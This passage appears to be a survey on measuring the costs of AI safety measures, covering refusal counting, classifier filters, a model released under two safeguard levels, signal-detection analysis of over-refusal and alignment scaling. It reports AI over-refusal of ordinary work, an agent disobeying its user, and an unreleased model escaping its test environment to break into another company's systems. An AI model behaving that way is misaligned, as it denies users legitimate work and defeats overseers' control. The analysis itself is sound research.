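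The researchers may also have counted some helpful answers as refusals. Their software classed a response as a refusal if it contained any of a list of phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful answer about malware might easily include advice to a student to look for potentially malicious files. This could inflate the refusal rates for malware analysis and for prompts with sensitive words, and so exaggerate the difference between those prompts and the rest.

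Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand. The software had flagged 50% of the responses as refusals, the researchers judged 35% to be refusals, and the software and researchers agreed on 80%. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds. But the software flagged only 12.2% of the full dataset, so the sample can't be representative. These figures imply that 65 of the 100 flagged responses were real refusals and that the software missed 5 among the other 100. Applying those error rates to the full dataset gives an overall refusal rate of about 12.3%, almost the same as the published one. The errors may roughly cancel in the total but still distort comparisons between tasks.

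The study also can't show how much the refusals hurt the students. The paper describes comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score but reports no result. A student who is refused can rephrase the request or ask a teammate. Campbell and colleagues argue that an autonomous agent may have neither option and could leave a system exposed while reporting the job complete, although they didn't test agents.

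### What filters add

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on the drawbacks of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the original version increased computing by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

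The average refusal rate doesn't show how much more often the filter blocks difficult science questions than easy ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the filter wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU but 26.05% of those from the PhD-level GPQA. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes. If one query in a thousand were as hard as the GPQA questions, blocking 26% of them would add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall refusal rate, even though a chemist asking such questions would lose about a quarter of the answers.

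Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the computing by checking most conversations with a probe. This is a simple formula applied to the internal activity that the model produces anyway, so it adds almost no work. The probe sends suspicious conversations to a separate classifier. The researchers compared this design with three others:

| Filter | Added computing (previous generation = 100) | Production queries refused (%) |
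|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and response together | 150 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050 |

The probe design adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. That agrees with the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is 0.8%. The percentage would be higher for a smaller model, because the same classifier would be larger relative to the model. The probe design needs about an eighth of the computing of the two-classifier design but refuses 14 more queries in every 100,000.

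Anthropic describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% reduction in refusals. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the previous generation's refusal rate was 0.073%, which makes the reduction about 32%. Different traffic or a different threshold for blocking may explain much of the difference between 0.38% and 0.073%.

The 0.05% flag rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on 1 January 2026. The filter ran in shadow mode, recording what it would have blocked without blocking it. The rate includes any flagged requests that were really harmful, so it is an upper limit on how often the filter wrongly flags a request. It excludes refusals by the model itself.

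Cunningham and colleagues report the added computation, but not the delay users experience. Their filter checks a response in batches of tokens as the model writes it, without waiting for the complete text. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and any noticeable delay would probably fall on those conversations.

### One model released with different safeguards

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for the public, has extra filters for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and some kinds of AI development. Claude Mythos 5, for a few approved partners, lacks the relevant safeguards. This is close to a natural experiment, because the two have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic kept the arrangement for the next version, as *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains.

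When a filter flags a request to Fable in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Developers using Anthropic's API get a refusal by default but can turn on the same fallback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives no separate cybersecurity scores for Fable because its filters fire so consistently on cybersecurity tests that it performs almost identically to Opus 4.8. The difference between the scores of Mythos and Opus 4.8 gives an estimate of how much performance Fable, the public version, loses.

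| Cybersecurity test | Mythos 5, safeguards off (%) | Opus 4.8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproduces a known flaw | 83.8 | 78.1 |
| OSS-Fuzz: makes a program crash | 80.0 | 61.5 |
| ExploitBench: stages of an attack completed | 78 | 40 |
| Firefox 147: builds a working exploit | 88.4 | 8.8 |

The estimated loss ranges from 6 to 80 points. Much of it is deliberate, since Anthropic added the filters to keep the public from using the model to build attacks. The safety cost is the part of the loss that falls on legitimate users, such as a company testing its own software, and the scores don't show how large that part is.

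The gap may be wider than the table shows, because Opus 4.8 has cybersecurity safeguards too. Anthropic reports in that model's card that it is somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cybersecurity tests without safeguards, but only about as capable when the safeguards are on. The safeguards therefore cancelled roughly one generation's improvement. However, Fable can do useful work before a filter flags an attempt. On ExploitBench, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns.

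Outside the restricted subjects, the two versions perform similarly, but the filters can still interrupt ordinary technical work. Digital Applied (2026), a secondary account of the card, reports that 20.9% of Fable's attempts at Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, triggered a refusal and fell back to Opus partway through.

### How fallback changes a score

A benchmark score for Fable can describe two models at once. Suppose the filters flag a share $f$ of the questions. Let $a$ be Fable's accuracy on the questions it answers and $b$ the fallback model's accuracy on the rest. Then

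$$\text{score with fallback} = (1-f)\,a + f\,b, \qquad \text{score with refusals as failures} = (1-f)\,a$$

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports both scores from Vals AI, an independent testing company. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, Fable scored 93.18% with fallback and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Opus answered the other 37.6% of questions correctly in Fable's place. The filters must therefore have flagged between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions, since Fable itself answered 55.56% correctly. On Vals AI's overall index, where few tasks involve restricted subjects, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable's score from 75.14% to 74.92%.

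Neither score shows what Fable would have achieved without filters. Calculating that would require its accuracy on the flagged questions, which only someone with access to Mythos could measure. If Mythos answered 95% of them correctly and Opus 90%, flagging 40% of the test would lower the score by 2 points with fallback to Opus and by 38 points without it. Fallback therefore prevents most of the loss on questions that the older model can already answer, but hardly any of it on a task such as the Firefox test.

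Scores on longer tasks are harder to interpret. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended work by agents, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus took over. The second group contained many science tasks, which may be harder, so the 5.2-point difference doesn't measure how much fallback lowers performance. The published figures are also hard to reconcile. The testers said that Fable refused about 35% of tasks, which should give a combined pass rate of about 21%, but they reported 22.0%, which would mean that Opus took over on only about 15%.

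Filters can also change after a test. Within two days of the release, Anthropic changed how its safeguard for AI development behaved. A score measured with filters on therefore applies to a particular date as well as a particular model.

Some evaluators could not run their tests on Fable. Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to expose its private questions on those terms.

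### Reports from users and incidents

Users have described many apparently mistaken blocks. thezvi complains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions causes a switch to Opus 4.8. seconds0 tried 120 questions on Fable, with Opus 4.8 as a control, and reports blocks on basic science, such as how long muscles take to restore a chemical energy store after exercise. In Claude Code these blocks appeared as errors, and a single error in one agent could halt a job involving several agents.

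Such reports can show that a failure happens, but people are more likely to publish a strange refusal than a normal answer, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of the failure rate. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes a session blocked after the word "hello!". The 5% in its headline is a rate of mistakes only if every block was wrong. A rate per session can also be much higher than a rate per request. If each request independently had a 0.1% chance of being blocked, about 5% of sessions with 50 requests would include a block.

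*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), a blog post for the security company Cisco Talos, describes a refusal during a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's usual cloud-based model refused to do the forensic work, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run itself. Bianco says that switching delayed the response, and that most organisations would struggle to switch as Hugging Face did. The case is good evidence that a refusal can obstruct a real investigation, but estimating the cost would require knowing how long the delay lasted and what the first model would have contributed.

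*Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident* (simeon_c, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 22 November 2026, makes a more ambitious claim. It discusses an AI agent that in effect refused to obey the author's co-founder, and attributes this directly to guardrails against misuse. It argues that training a model to resist every attempt to extract dangerous help makes it "paranoid" about anything related, to the point of acting against its own user.

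The post interprets one incident and includes no comparison showing that the agent would have behaved differently without guardrails. An ambiguous instruction, a flaw in the surrounding software or a general tendency to persist with a task could also produce disobedience. The language of trauma and paranoia is not evidence about the mechanism. simeon_c acknowledges that the question needs experiments and proposes several.

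One proposal is to give models a series of tasks that come steadily closer to cybersecurity and measure misbehaviour at each step. simeon_c predicts that misbehaviour would rise steeply. But a rise alone wouldn't show that the guardrails were the cause, since cybersecurity tasks may offer more opportunities for drastic action. Another proposal addresses this problem by separately varying the safeguards trained into the model and the filters around it. Comparing Fable with Mythos would test only the filters, because both have the same weights. Testing the trained safeguards would require a version without them. Anthropic made a "helpful-only" version of Mythos for its risk assessments, but it still sometimes considered refusing dangerous biology tasks, so it isn't a perfect baseline.

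### Why developers accept these costs

Anthropic's main reason for the safeguards is the harm an unrestricted model could do. It judges that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. Its cybersecurity filters deliberately cover activities that serve both attack and defence, because the same request can come from an attacker or a defender.

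The company also chose to release Fable sooner with filters that block too much. It says it put robustness and coverage first to allow the faster launch, and that it would improve precision afterwards. The alternative may therefore have been a later release, or one limited to approved partners, as with the earlier Mythos Preview. A biologist using Fable loses some answers that an unrestricted Mythos would give, but gets a better model than Opus 4.8 for everything the filters allow and still has Opus for most of the rest.

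Special access can restore some of what legitimate users lose. Anthropic directs security professionals to Opus 4.8 through a verification programme, and was introducing a similar scheme to give approved biologists access to Mythos. Users then have to apply and wait, and anyone who discovers they need access during an attack may not have time.

Bianco disputes whether the protection justifies the burden on defenders in cybersecurity. He argues that attackers can choose openly available models with fewer restrictions, while defenders who depend on commercial services face the refusals. If the open models can do the same work as Mythos, its filter mostly inconveniences defenders. But Mythos's large lead over Opus 4.8 on the Firefox test makes it plausible that it can build exploits the open models can't, in which case the filter withholds something attackers couldn't easily get elsewhere.

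## How to compare costs across systems

Changes in a single test score aren't enough to compare how much safety training reduces performance in different models. Suppose safety training lowers one company's model's score on a maths test by 3 points and another's by 1 point. The models may have started from different baselines and may not be equally safe now. They may also have lost skills that the test doesn't measure, or become less useful to different groups of users.

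The starting score matters because losing the same number of points increases errors by a larger percentage when the starting score is higher. A fall from 95% to 92% raises the error rate from 5% to 8%, which is 60% more mistakes. A fall from 50% to 47% raises it from 50% to 53%, which is only 6% more.

The level of safety each system reaches matters just as much. DirectRefusal reduced s1.1-32B's accuracy far more than SafeChain did, but it also removed nearly all the harmful answers. Ranking safeguards by lost accuracy alone would favour those that remove fewer harmful answers.

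### What each measure captures

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Score difference | Lost accuracy on tasks with known answers | Losses on other tasks, and how hard the lost points are to regain |
| Pairwise preference | Missing detail and other losses short of a refusal | The size of each loss |
| KL divergence | How far behaviour has moved from a reference model | Whether the change matters to anyone |
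| Pareto frontier | The best performance available at each level of safety | Any setting that nobody has tested |
| Area under the frontier | The whole frontier in one number | Which level of safety the developer needs |
| Extra compute | Lost performance in a unit with a price | Losses that no amount of computing recovers |

Pairwise preference, which Yoon and colleagues used to compare languages, counts a slightly clumsy sentence and a missing dosage equally, as one lost comparison each. It also compares each model only with its own unconstrained version, so a model that loses 60% of its comparisons may still give better answers than one that loses 55%.

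KL divergence is a poor guide to cost even within one model, and it is even harder to compare across models with different references. Any frontier that uses it as an axis has the same problem. Monteiro Paes and colleagues could rank training algorithms against one curve because the algorithms started from the same model and optimized the same reward, but another company's model would need its own curve.

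Frontiers can also cross, and ranking models by the area under them is then misleading. Suppose model P keeps 98% of its reference model's task success when it blocks 80% of attacks, and 76% when it blocks 99%. Model Q keeps 90% and 82% at the same two block rates. If both frontiers are straight lines, P has the larger area, because it averages 87% and Q averages 86%. A developer that has to block 99% of attacks should still choose Q.

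### Two systems that refuse different amounts

System A refuses 98% of harmful requests and 12% of harmless ones, while System B refuses 94% and 5%. A is safer and B is more useful, but these rates don't immediately show whether either is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates that ability from the willingness to refuse. It treats a system as if it gave every request a danger score and refused those above a threshold. The scores of harmful and harmless requests form two overlapping bell curves, which the simplest version of the theory assumes to be equally wide. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is the discrimination $d'$. The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres is the criterion $c$. If $H$ is the share of harmful requests the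 system refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For example, $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.98)$ is 2.05. A lower $c$ means a system that refuses more readily.

| System | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 12% | 2.05 | −1.17 | 3.23 | −0.44 |
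| B | 94% | 5% | 1.55 | −1.64 | 3.20 | 0.05 |

The two systems discriminate almost equally well and differ mainly in where they set the threshold. If B's developer lowered its threshold until B refused 98% of harmful requests, as A does, B would also refuse about 12.6% of harmless ones. At equal safety, the gap in over-refusal is 0.6 points rather than 7, and it favours A instead of B. Even that gap may be noise, because with 250 requests of each kind, the standard error of each $d'$ is about 0.2.

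The better threshold depends on the traffic and on how bad each mistake is. Let $p$ be the share of requests that are harmful, and let answering a harmful request be $L$ times as bad as refusing a harmless one. A has the lower expected loss if

$$L > \frac{0.12 - 0.05}{0.98 - 0.94}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p} = 1.75\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The table gives the expected number of mistakes in 10,000 requests.

| Harmful share | A answers harmful | A refuses harmless | B answers harmful | B refuses harmless | A is better if L exceeds |
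|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 1,199 | 0.6 | 500 | 1,748 |
| 1% | 2 | 1,188 | 6 | 495 | 173 |
| 10% | 20 | 1,080 | 60 | 450 | 16 |

When 1% of requests are harmful, choosing A prevents four harmful answers but adds 693 refusals. That is probably worthwhile if the harmful answers are working instructions for a weapon, but probably not if they are crude jokes. A single threshold for every subject is therefore hard to justify.

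The developer may not have to choose between A and B at all. Under the same assumptions, the best threshold is

$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{1-p}{pL}$$

With $d' = 3.2$, 1% harmful traffic and $L = 1{,}000$, the best system would refuse 99% of harmful requests and 19% of harmless ones. With $L = 10$, it would refuse 81% and 1%.

This calculation treats each request as separate, but an attacker can try again. If ten rephrasings had independent chances of success, at least one would get past A 18% of the time and past B 46% of the time. The gap between the systems would then be 28 percentage points, compared with 4 points for a single request (98% against 94%).

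*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applied this method to 13 models and 72 system prompts. The prompts set different priorities, such as answering directly or refusing anything unsafe, and came in vague and explicit versions. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusal than when it stressed answering. The prompts changed discrimination much less, and the direction of the change varied between models.

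Making the prompts more explicit, with a default action for doubtful cases, lowered the average $c$ from 0.506 to 0.363. Average $d'$ rose from 2.36 to 2.41, a difference that could be chance. For a model with exactly those averages, refusals would rise from about 75% to 80% of harmful requests and from 4.6% to 5.8% of harmless ones. Most of the change came from a lower threshold for refusing, but someone who looked only at the harmful requests would mistake it for better judgement.

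Their $d'$ values are a less reliable way to rank the models, because the ten open models faced 850 requests while the three commercial ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, faced only 28 to 30. Under the standard correction for perfect scores, a model that makes no mistakes gets a lower $d'$ when it is tested on fewer requests. It would get 3.57 on 20 safe and 8 unsafe requests, each asked once, and 6.02 on the 250 safe and 600 unsafe requests in the larger set.

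The method also scored any response other than a plain refusal as compliance, even when the model turned down a dangerous request and offered a safe alternative.

The bell curves are also an assumption. If the danger scores of harmful requests vary more than those of harmless ones, $d'$ changes with the threshold. Testing each system at several thresholds would reveal this change, which a single pair of refusal rates can't show. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same approach to the decision to act, where a false alarm means acting when the model should not.

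### Converting losses into compute

Leike's unit, the extra compute a model needs to regain its lost performance, makes losses on different tests easier to compare. A developer can similarly convert a loss into training compute by using the scores of smaller and larger models from the same family.

Suppose safety training lowers a score by 1 point in two model families. In one family, ten times the training compute normally adds 5 points, so regaining the lost point would take $10^{1/5}$, or 1.6 times, the compute. In the other, it adds only 2 points, so regaining the point would take $10^{1/2}$, or 3.2 times, the compute. These estimates are only as accurate as the curve relating compute to score, and the conversion fails near a test's maximum score, where more compute hardly changes the result.

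OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a cost in inference compute, the computing a model uses to produce its answers. A chain of thought is a reasoning model's written working. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another model, can use such evidence to predict properties of the reasoning model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated.

The researchers trained a series of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of a hundred, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. They then compared the monitorability of models with the same average score on science, maths and coding tests. A small model that reasoned at length could match the score of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. They call the extra inference compute the small model uses the "monitorability tax".

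The tax can be measured as extra compute or as lost capability, depending on whether the developer has a target score or a fixed amount of compute. Suppose a large model scores 70 with one unit of compute, and a small model needs three units to score 70. If the developer wants a score of 70, the tax for using the small model is two units of compute. If the developer was going to use three units anyway, and the large model would have scored 74 with them, the tax is 4 points.

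Matching the models on capability makes this a much fairer comparison than most, although it uses only one training run per model. OpenAI notes that its medium-sized model seemed to be an outlier, perhaps for that reason. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, so the small model might fall behind on unfamiliar work. And the comparison leaves out how long users wait, which could matter more to them than the amount of computing used.

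### Effort at a fixed level of safety

A comparison can hold safety fixed instead of capability. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a preprint from October 2026 that has not had peer review, asks how the "alignment burden" of reaching a fixed safety target grows with model size. Canale defines the burden in three ways:

- the number of distinct failures that a fixed search finds
- the training data or compute needed to reach the target
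- the capability lost on the way to the target

The preprint measures only the second. It fits a power law to the burden, $B = aN^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the burden grows more slowly than a budget proportional to model size. For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.5, a model 100 times as large needs 10 times the safety compute.

| Behaviour | Models | Target | Exponent (95% interval) |
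|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to attacks on a spam classifier | Pythia, 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters | At most 10% of attacks succeed | 0.60 (0.42 to 0.78) |
| Truthfulness | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | At most 10% false answers | −0.05 (−0.39 to 0.22) |
| Stated dispositions, such as seeking power | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | At most 5% risky answers | 0.48 (0.36 to 0.60) |

For sycophancy, here meaning agreement with whatever view the user has stated, the estimate was 0.89. The interval Canale uses for verdicts ran from 0.52 to 1.27, so the result is undetermined, and the burden could grow more slowly or faster than the model.

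The Pythia figure comes from a reanalysis of public data on adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks against it. The original experimenters gave the smallest model 60 rounds of training and the largest only 5, and the attacks strengthened at different speeds. Canale acknowledges that these differences probably make the exponent too low. For the four smallest models, which had the same training schedule, the exponent was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87.

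Canale ran the training for the Qwen2.5 models, using the same method at every size. The truthfulness exponent was near zero, so total compute hardly changed with model size. A model ten times as large used about ten times the compute per example but needed only about a tenth as many examples.

Much of this advantage came from the models' different starting points. Before any correction, the smallest model chose the false answer 53% of the time and the largest 12%, already close to the target of 10%. When Canale instead required each model to halve its own error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57 and the result became undetermined. A fixed target therefore shows what it takes to make a given model acceptable, but not which model responds better to safety training.

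The exponents were also higher for the largest models tested, those with 7 billion parameters or more, at 0.63 for truthfulness and 0.59 for dispositions. Extrapolating the overall exponents to even larger models would therefore probably make safety look easier than it is.

None of these figures measures lost capability. The Qwen2.5 experiments counted a target as met only if accuracy on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, stayed within 2 points of its starting value. Two models could have the same burden while one lost nothing and the other lost almost 2 points. Canale's full protocol would also limit over-refusal, but these experiments used two-choice questions, which couldn't measure it. The burden figures also leave out finding failures and checking the results. Evaluation alone took 45% to 71% of the computing time for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

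### Threats to validity

Some safety tests largely measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked whether models with higher scores also ranked higher on safety and alignment tests. The rank correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, compared with an average of 0.68 between pairs of capability tests. The first two figures slightly overstate the resemblance, because a combined score is less noisy than a single test and so tends to correlate more strongly with other tests.

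The models in that study are old, but Canale's results before any corrective training show that size still affects safety scores, sometimes for the worse. False answers fell from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, but agreement with the user's stated view rose from 61% to 96%. Risky dispositions showed no clear trend. A company that compares its large model with a rival's small one could therefore report better or worse safety even if neither company has done any safety work. Comparing each model with its own reference removes most of this problem.

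Systems are hard to compare on a test where they all score near the limit. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest prompts, a range too narrow to rank them well. On FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts, they refused 15.2% to 45.2%.

The way researchers count refusals can matter as much as the prompts. Software that looked for typical opening phrases put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8% and Claude Opus 5's at 7.0%. A judge that assessed the responses put the rates at 20.9% and 11.5%, which narrowed the gap from 25.8 percentage points to 9.4. The counts differed because GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal and then answered, while Opus 5 refused in a more conversational way.

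Model judges also make mistakes. Gupta and Tanwisuth used an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to label responses, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on 72 of 105 responses. Most of the disagreements involved safe alternatives, which matter most when a study tries to separate caution from unhelpfulness.

Even a judge with the same error rates for both systems can change their ranking. Suppose it misses 10% of real refusals and wrongly labels 5% of other responses as refusals. A's measured $d'$ would fall from 3.23 to 2.22 and B's from 3.20 to 2.36, so B would appear to discriminate better. This happens because the judge's errors in measuring the hit rate lower $d'$ more when the true rate is 98%, as it is for A, than when it is 94%, as it is for B.

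A test may also never trigger the safeguards. Yoon and colleagues point out that ordinary harmless tasks rarely do, so a drop in performance on those tasks reflects side effects of training, such as forgetting, rather than the safeguards themselves. A loss near zero can also mean that the safeguards don't work. The researchers explain Qwen3's smaller losses outside English this way.

A product's test results may be a poor measure of the model inside it. On the hardest OR-Bench prompts, a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. The classifier accounted for nearly three quarters of the over-refusal, and Anthropic could adjust it without retraining the model.

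### A protocol for a fair comparison

The following procedure would let two developers compare what safety costs their users.

1. **Set the terms in advance.** Choose the harms to prevent, the expected mix of traffic and the relative price of each mistake before seeing any results. Use different prices for subjects with very different risks.

2. **Build a matching reference for each system.** Train a second copy with ordinary examples in place of the safety data, matched for number, length and quality. An outsider who can't do this should name the substitute, such as a version with its refusals disabled, and test it for other damage.

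3. **Bring both systems to the same level of safety.** Adjust their thresholds, prompts or training until each meets the same limit on harmful answers, under attacks with the same budget. Use attacks that neither developer trained on. For a limit of 1%, a system needs about 300 independent attacks without a single failure to give 95% confidence. If a system can't reach the limit, report that instead of comparing it at a weaker one.

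4. **Test several kinds of work.** Include ordinary tasks, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and long tasks in which one refusal can stop everything. Check that the safeguards respond to some of the prompts and that the reference models don't already score near 100%. Report specialist fields and languages separately.

5. **Use enough questions.** Give each system and its reference the same ones. If 5% of answers change between right and wrong, a test with 500 questions has a standard error of about 1 point, which is too large to detect a 1-point loss. With 5,000 questions it is about 0.3.

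6. **Measure more than refusals.** Record accuracy, pairwise preference, delay and added compute, and separate refusals by the model from blocks by a filter. Show the judge each pair in both orders without naming the systems. Have several people check a sample in every language, especially partial answers and safe alternatives.

7. **Report gains as well as losses.** Give each result with its sign and a margin of error, and repeat the training where possible. Convert losses into compute only if the family's scores still rise steadily with compute.

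8. **Repeat the comparison at nearby safety levels.** This shows whether the ranking depends on the chosen limit. Then apply the prices from the first step.

If systems A and B were matched at 98%, their over-refusal rates would be so close that telling them apart would take thousands of harmless requests. The choice would then depend on differences that refusal rates don't measure, such as which system gives fuller answers, responds faster or works better in its users' languages.
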